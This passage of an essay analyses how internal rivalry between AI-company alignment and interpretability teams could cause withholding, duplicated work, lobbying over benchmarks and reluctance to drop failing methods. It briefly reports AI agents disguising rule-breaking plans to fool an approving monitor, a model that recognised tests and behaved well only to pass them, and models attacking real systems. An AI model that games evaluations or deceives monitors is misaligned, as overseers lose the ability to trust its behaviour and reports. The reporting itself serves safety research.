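Frequent forum posts are little evidence about withholding, because the sharing condition predicts that agents will share openly when they can't lose budget to each other. Even without that competition, agents can fail to share. Park and colleagues cite an August 2026 Anthropic report in which agents went along with one another and failed to pass on decisive evidence. An experimenter could test for strategic withholding by giving the next day's compute to the agent with the highest score and checking whether the others posted less.

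The agents had little reason to lobby either, because Chen and colleagues gave every method the same training budget. The closest they came was trying to mislead the monitoring model that had to approve each method before training. Chen and colleagues found eight cases in which agents disguised a plan that broke the rules, among the 39 methods out of 1,601 that they flagged for cheating. Agents without careers may still chase a score, but these agents were trying to get round the rules rather than take resources from another agent.

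An agent that drops a project loses no staff or reputation. In the digit contest, three agents adopted a fourth's design within ten minutes of seeing its result, but this is almost no evidence of how long a human team known for a particular method would take to give it up. The agents in *AutoScientists* (2026) can merge or split their teams if the affected teams agree. Human units could easily protect themselves under such a rule by refusing.

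Agents sometimes persist with an approach for reasons other than private benefit. *Athanor* (2026) cites an analysis in which agents training small models rarely changed strategy from one attempt to the next. Stopping quickly is also not always good. Late in the digit contest, one agent had a 1,993-byte design when the team's best was 1,970 bytes. The agent combined it with part of a colleague's design instead of dropping it, and the winning program came from that combination.

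## How the costs would appear among alignment teams

No study has measured rivalry between alignment teams. Predictions about it rest on studies of other organizations, such as drug companies and weapons laboratories, and on a few public episodes at AI companies, most of which concern something else. Claims about how alignment teams would treat each other are therefore inferences unless a documented case supports them.

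### How AI companies divide the work

Anthropic has an alignment team and a separate interpretability team. According to its *Alignment* page, the alignment team trains Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, tests models for bad behaviour, and builds safeguards around them. The interpretability team used to work mainly towards a full understanding of how neural networks operate. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has turned to research that should help with safety within about 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model does not put into words.

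The two charters therefore overlap more than they used to. Lindsey reports that the interpretability team has put a lot of effort into investigating incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems, and the same investigation appears on the alignment team's page. Nothing public suggests that the teams competed over it.

OpenAI has repeatedly reorganized its safety work. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the safety teams would answer to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. It was the second time in less than two years that the company had put safety under a research lead. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and had split the work by subject among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin,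 2026) gives both accounts. According to the company, separate research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain.

Both accounts describe teams divided by subject, which should leave little overlap between their charters to fight over. But Constantin points out that no single team now has the whole picture. A danger that involves both hacking and biology might get less attention than one team covering both would give it, even if everybody cooperates.

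Google DeepMind's interpretability team has a looser charter. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, says that the team's members choose important problems that suit their skills and do not much care whether "interpretability" still describes the work. Teams that define themselves this way can easily move into each other's areas of work, the fluid kind of overlap that Birkinshaw and Lingblad expected in changing fields.

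### What the teams compete for

Alignment teams would most obviously compete for compute. According to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), OpenAI's leaders reassessed each team's compute budget every quarter in 2024, and teams could ask for extra "flex" compute between reviews. AI agents probably make compute matter more. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for each automated researcher's use of the model, compared with $150 an hour for human researchers. A small team with a lot of compute can now run far more experiments than its size would once have allowed, so losing a compute review may set it back more than losing a colleague.

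Teams also need access to unreleased models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. The researchers used it in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and it revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. A team without a place in the audit would have had to wait for another chance to show that its method worked on a new frontier model.

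Competition for staff and for leaders' attention is harder to see from outside the organization. The best evidence that attention matters comes from a dispute over compute, but only one side of that dispute was an alignment team.

### Superalignment and the contest with product teams

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, Superalignment, to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over the next four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to that. Leaders routinely refused its requests for flex compute. In May 2024 the team's heads, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

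Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% in each of the first three years with most of the compute in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, leaders could have refused nearly every request in the first year and still claimed to be on schedule. A promise of compute is of little use to a team unless it specifies an amount for each budget period.

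The sources spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for compute, and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Five sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the problem had existed from the start. After Sutskever left, the sources said, nobody on the team had enough influence to argue successfully for its compute.

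That resembles the advantage of well-connected managers in Duchin and Sosyura's study. However, Superalignment was competing with products and leadership's other priorities, and Kahn does not report that another alignment team received the compute Superalignment was refused. The case shows that an alignment team can lose a budget contest, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how two alignment teams would behave towards each other.

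Pressure from product teams could lead alignment teams to cooperate more or to compete more. The motorcycle riders Hallila studied competed less with colleagues when their firm faced an outside threat, and alignment teams might likewise unite against a common rival. How headquarters sets the budget probably matters more. Teams that share one fixed sum for alignment work are direct rivals, but if each applies to a large company-wide pool, one team's success barely reduces the money available to the others.

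### How alignment differs from drug research

A drug company eventually gets a trial result, whereas Chen and colleagues call measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". Benchmarks exist for particular failures such as deception, but they can mislead. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero. Google DeepMind recounts that the model had become better at recognizing tests and was behaving well to pass them. When interpretability researchers partly suppressed this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%.

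Success on today's models is also weak evidence about later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025) considers most current language models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. This makes the chance that a project succeeds, *p* in the termination rule, very hard to estimate, so a team's private benefit from continuing can determine the decision without anyone noticing.

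Negative results are unusually valuable in alignment because many teams may be using the same method, and a company might rely on it to decide whether a model is safe to release. A team that hides a method's failure can therefore do much more harm than one that delays reporting a success. In drug development, by comparison, a failure mostly discredits one compound and perhaps its biological target.

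Researchers may also be known more for a method than for any result, because few results are undisputed. If they give up the method, they lose some of their standing, a private benefit that headquarters cannot easily replace.

Other features of the field should make rivalry milder. Teams publish a great deal, which secures credit they might otherwise fear losing to another team in their organization. Teams also collaborate across organizations. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), about why some traits become more common as models train, has authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Such collaborations are encouraging, but they are easier than collaborations within one organization because the teams do not draw on the same budget. Among units that compete for internal resources, Tsai found no link between informal contact and knowledge sharing.

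Researchers change jobs easily, which should make them less dependent on any one agenda. Subhash Kantamneni published a negative result on one interpretability method in 2025 with two members of Google DeepMind's team, and by May 2026 he was developing another method at Anthropic. But a team leader with outside offers can also use them to bargain for compute, as in Scharfstein and Stein's model.

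A shared mission should help as well, since people who mainly want AI to be safe will count another team's success partly as their own. In *Anthropic's core views on AI safety* (2023), the company said it wanted its safety research to cover scenarios ranging from those where the problem turns out to be easy to those where it is extremely difficult. A team that accepts this has less reason to resent another team that plans for a different scenario. But people who think the stakes are enormous can also become very sure that their own team should get the compute.

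### Withholding, duplication and lobbying

Alignment teams that withheld information would probably still publish their successes, because those bring credit. They would be more likely to hold back failed experiments, or the conditions under which a detector stops working, at least until after the next compute review. There is no public account of an alignment team doing this to another team in the same organization.

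There is, however, some evidence that alignment teams share a lot. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present an improved tool in *Circuits Updates*, a series in which Anthropic's interpretability team shares preliminary work and asks readers to treat it like remarks at a lab meeting. evhub's essay began as an internal Anthropic document, and in the acknowledgements evhub thanks people at Anthropic and Redwood Research for comments. These examples don't show what the teams leave out, or whether one team tells another about a problem before the budget meeting or after it.

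Duplicated work would most likely mean two teams building detectors or tests for the same misbehaviour. This could easily happen at Anthropic, where the interpretability team now works on monitoring. The overlap would be useful if the teams' methods missed different cases, but wasteful if both teams used the same training examples and so missed the same ones.

Too little variety may be the greater danger. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved from long-term understanding towards problems they can work on now. Each had reasons, but if every team responds to the same pressures, several could end up working on near-term monitoring and hardly any on long-term understanding, much as copies of one AI model converged on a few methods.

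Lobbying would probably focus on the choice of test. If nobody agrees on what counts as success, a team can gain more by persuading the director to adopt a favourable benchmark than by improving its method. In interpretability, for example, the choice of task largely determines which method wins. Simple classifiers beat sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into recognizable concepts, at detecting harmful requests, but Google DeepMind still considers the autoencoders powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for.

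The essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to this kind of selection without blaming anyone for lobbying. It argues that when interpretability has to do better on practical tasks than methods that need fewer resources, the work that survives is whatever passed that test, which may not be the work that produced understanding. One partial answer is to use several tests at once. Chen and colleagues scored their agents by the geometric mean of three to five benchmarks, so a method that made no progress on one of them scored zero overall, however well it did on the rest. This works for failures that already have benchmarks, but it does not help a director compare a theory of how models learn with a better monitor.

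### Teams that cut back their own methods

Contrary to the simplest prediction about reluctance, at least two prominent teams have not defended their best-known methods for as long as they could.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In March 2025, team members Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a test of whether these could detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised by jailbreaks that were not in the detector's training data. A linear classifier that read the model's internal activity was almost perfect. A detector using one autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on those with new jailbreaks, and retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap.

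Smith and colleagues did not think this result alone justified a change of course. They also cited disappointing results from other groups. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), for example, found that simple methods could match the autoencoders even on several tasks where autoencoders had looked promising. Two people worked on both studies, so the studies are not fully independent, but other groups had also reported poor results on different tasks. Smith's team then made autoencoder research a lower priority and suggested that the whole field had invested too much in it. If the other groups had kept their failures private, the team might have continued the research for longer.

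Neel Nanda, who leads the team, went further in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He once hoped for the most ambitious version of interpretability, but now thinks it is probably dead.

Lindsey's December 2026 update describes a similar shift at Anthropic, away from breaking models down into components that people can understand. The shift is partly a response to new demands on the team. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people catch less by reading what the models write, and recent incidents have increased the need to find out why a model misbehaved.

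These cases are weaker evidence against the simple prediction than they seem. The termination rule predicts that a team will stop more readily if it keeps its people and budget. Both teams went on to other work, and there is no public report that either lost resources to a sibling team. Lindsey's team may have gained influence, since research that helps with the next release is easier to justify to leadership. A harder test would be a team that ended its main project knowing that the compute would go to a rival.

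There is also a selection problem, because teams that continue with a failing method don't announce it. It is also unclear whether DeepMind stopped promptly. The team later wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" and had learned little about its main question in the first six months. It attributes the slow progress to measuring the wrong thing. It had been improving how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activity, without knowing how accurate they had to be to be useful. The team would probably have failed to find a good test even without a rival.

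The team now limits open-ended exploration to about two weeks. Researchers then look for a task that could test their ideas, and move on if they cannot find one. A project dropped that early has had little time to affect anyone's reputation.

Cutting back can also be premature. Researchers built sparse autoencoders mainly because networks seemed to jumble unrelated concepts together. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had misread the evidence for this. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in an early image model made sense to researchers, but Cammarata found that 99% to 100% did after ordinary improvements to the design. If this working hypothesis is right, it supports giving up the autoencoders but suggests that the older goal of understanding whole networks is more achievable than Nanda thinks.

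### Signs to look for

An outsider can compare publication dates, author lists and benchmarks. A manager can also see compute logs and the dates of internal reports. The signs in this table are inferences from mechanisms in other organizations, and each has a possible innocent explanation.

| Cost | Possible sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld information | Sibling teams learn of a failed experiment after the compute review, or from a public paper | The team was still checking the result, or security rules limited who could see it |
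| Duplicated work | Two teams build tests for the same behaviour from the same examples, and neither cites the other | Headquarters asked for a replication |
| Lobbying | A team changes its benchmark just before a review, and its method scores better on the new one | The old benchmark had become too easy |
| Reluctance to stop | A team misses a target it set for itself and continues with new reasons | The new reasons are good |

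Timing helps to separate the explanations. Checking a result takes about as long in any month, so if a team regularly reports bad news just after the review, caution is an unlikely reason for the delay. Reluctance is easier to judge if a team has said in advance what would change its mind. After moving away from autoencoders, Smith and colleagues named what would bring them back, such as real progress on the method's main flaws.

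### A year of compute reviews

The AI company in the first section has an interpretability team, an oversight team, and a research director who divides 100 units of compute between them each quarter. Suppose that each unit spent on sound research is worth one point and any other unit is worth nothing. Both teams are building lie detectors and tuning them on the same public collection of lies, although neither knows that the other uses it. In every example, researchers had told the model to lie. Lies that a model tells on its own look different, so a detector tuned on this collection misses many of them.

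In one version of the year, each team presents and defends its own results.

In the first quarter, each team has 50 units and spends 5 preparing for the review. Late in the quarter, the interpretability team notices that its detector misses uninstructed lies. Its members think they can fix this and expect to lose compute and perhaps two researchers if they mention it. They tell the director, truthfully, that the detector catches 96% of the lies in the public collection. The oversight team reports 85%, so the director moves 10 units to interpretability.

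In the second quarter, the interpretability team spends 30 of its 60 units on the detector and makes no progress. The oversight team spends 15 of its 40 units discovering the same flaw in the examples, then switches to better ones. The new examples are harder, so the team's score drops to 78%, and the director sees no reason to give it more units.

**Third quarter.** Another 30 units go into the failed detector. Then an audit of a new model turns up lies that it missed.

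**Fourth quarter.** The director cuts the interpretability team to 30 units and gives oversight 70. Two interpretability researchers leave the company.

The director now runs the same year with different rules:

- *Separate valuation.* A small group of evaluators takes 8 units each quarter and tests both detectors on hidden examples. As at SmithKline Beecham, the teams settle what each project is worth before anyone discusses budgets. Chen and colleagues do something similar with AI agents, which must write up each method before seeing its result.
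- *Protected staff.* Each team keeps its researchers all year, whatever it stops working on, with enough compute to keep them busy.
- *Cross-review.* Each team spends 2 units a quarter trying to break the other's detector, and the team under review has three weeks to respond before the director hears.

The interpretability team now reports the flaw at the end of the first quarter, because nobody will lose a job over it. The oversight team discards the bad examples at once. The interpretability team drops the detector and starts an unfamiliar project. For two quarters, its 20 units are worth half as much there as they would have been with the oversight team.

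| Where the year's 400 units go | Each team defends its own results | With the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing for reviews | 40 | 8 |
| Working on the failed detector | 60 | 0 |
| Rediscovering a known flaw | 15 | 0 |
| Separate evaluators | 0 | 32 |
| Cross-review | 0 | 16 |
| Slow start on the new project | 0 | 20 |
| Sound research | 285 | 324 |

The evaluators require no extra effort here, since they use the 32 units that the teams no longer spend on presentations. In practice, the teams might put some of that effort into winning over the evaluators. The company also comes to depend on one set of hidden examples. If those have the same flaw as the public collection, the evaluators will confidently recommend the wrong detector.

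Protecting staff loses 20 units in this example, and would lose more if the oversight team badly needed two of the interpretability researchers. The guarantee would also protect a team that had stopped trying.

Cross-review takes 16 units and finds nothing beyond what the interpretability team has already reported. It also gives the oversight team a reason to exaggerate, because that team may receive some of the compute from a cancelled project. The director could keep funding out of the review, as the weapons laboratories do, by letting the team under review keep the freed compute until the end of the year, but the compute would then go to a less valuable use.

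Whether the company needs every rule depends on what the interpretability team knows. The next table shows the points from sound research if the detector has no flaw, if it has a flaw the team knows about, and if it has a flaw the team has missed.

| | No flaw | Flaw the team knows about | Flaw the team has missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each team defends its own results | 360 | 285 | 300 |
| Protected staff only | 360 | 340 | 290 |
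| All three rules | 344 | 324 | 324 |

If the team knows about the flaw, protecting its staff is enough, provided that this persuades the team to speak up. Protection does not help if the team has missed the flaw. The project then runs until the audit, and the team has to start a new one in the fourth quarter. (Without any of the rules, the total is 300 instead of 285 because the oversight team is the first to discover the flaw, so its 15 units count as sound research.) The bottom row assumes that cross-review catches the flaw in the first quarter.

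Adding separate valuation and cross-review to protected staff therefore loses 16 points in most years and gains 34 in a year when a team has missed a flaw. Counting only compute, the additions are worthwhile if the chance of a missed flaw is above 32%. If the chance is 5%, they would also have to prevent harm equivalent to at least 270 points, or about eight months of both teams' compute, in a year with a missed flaw. A company might well accept the expected loss of compute if it would otherwise release a model whose lies its detector cannot catch.
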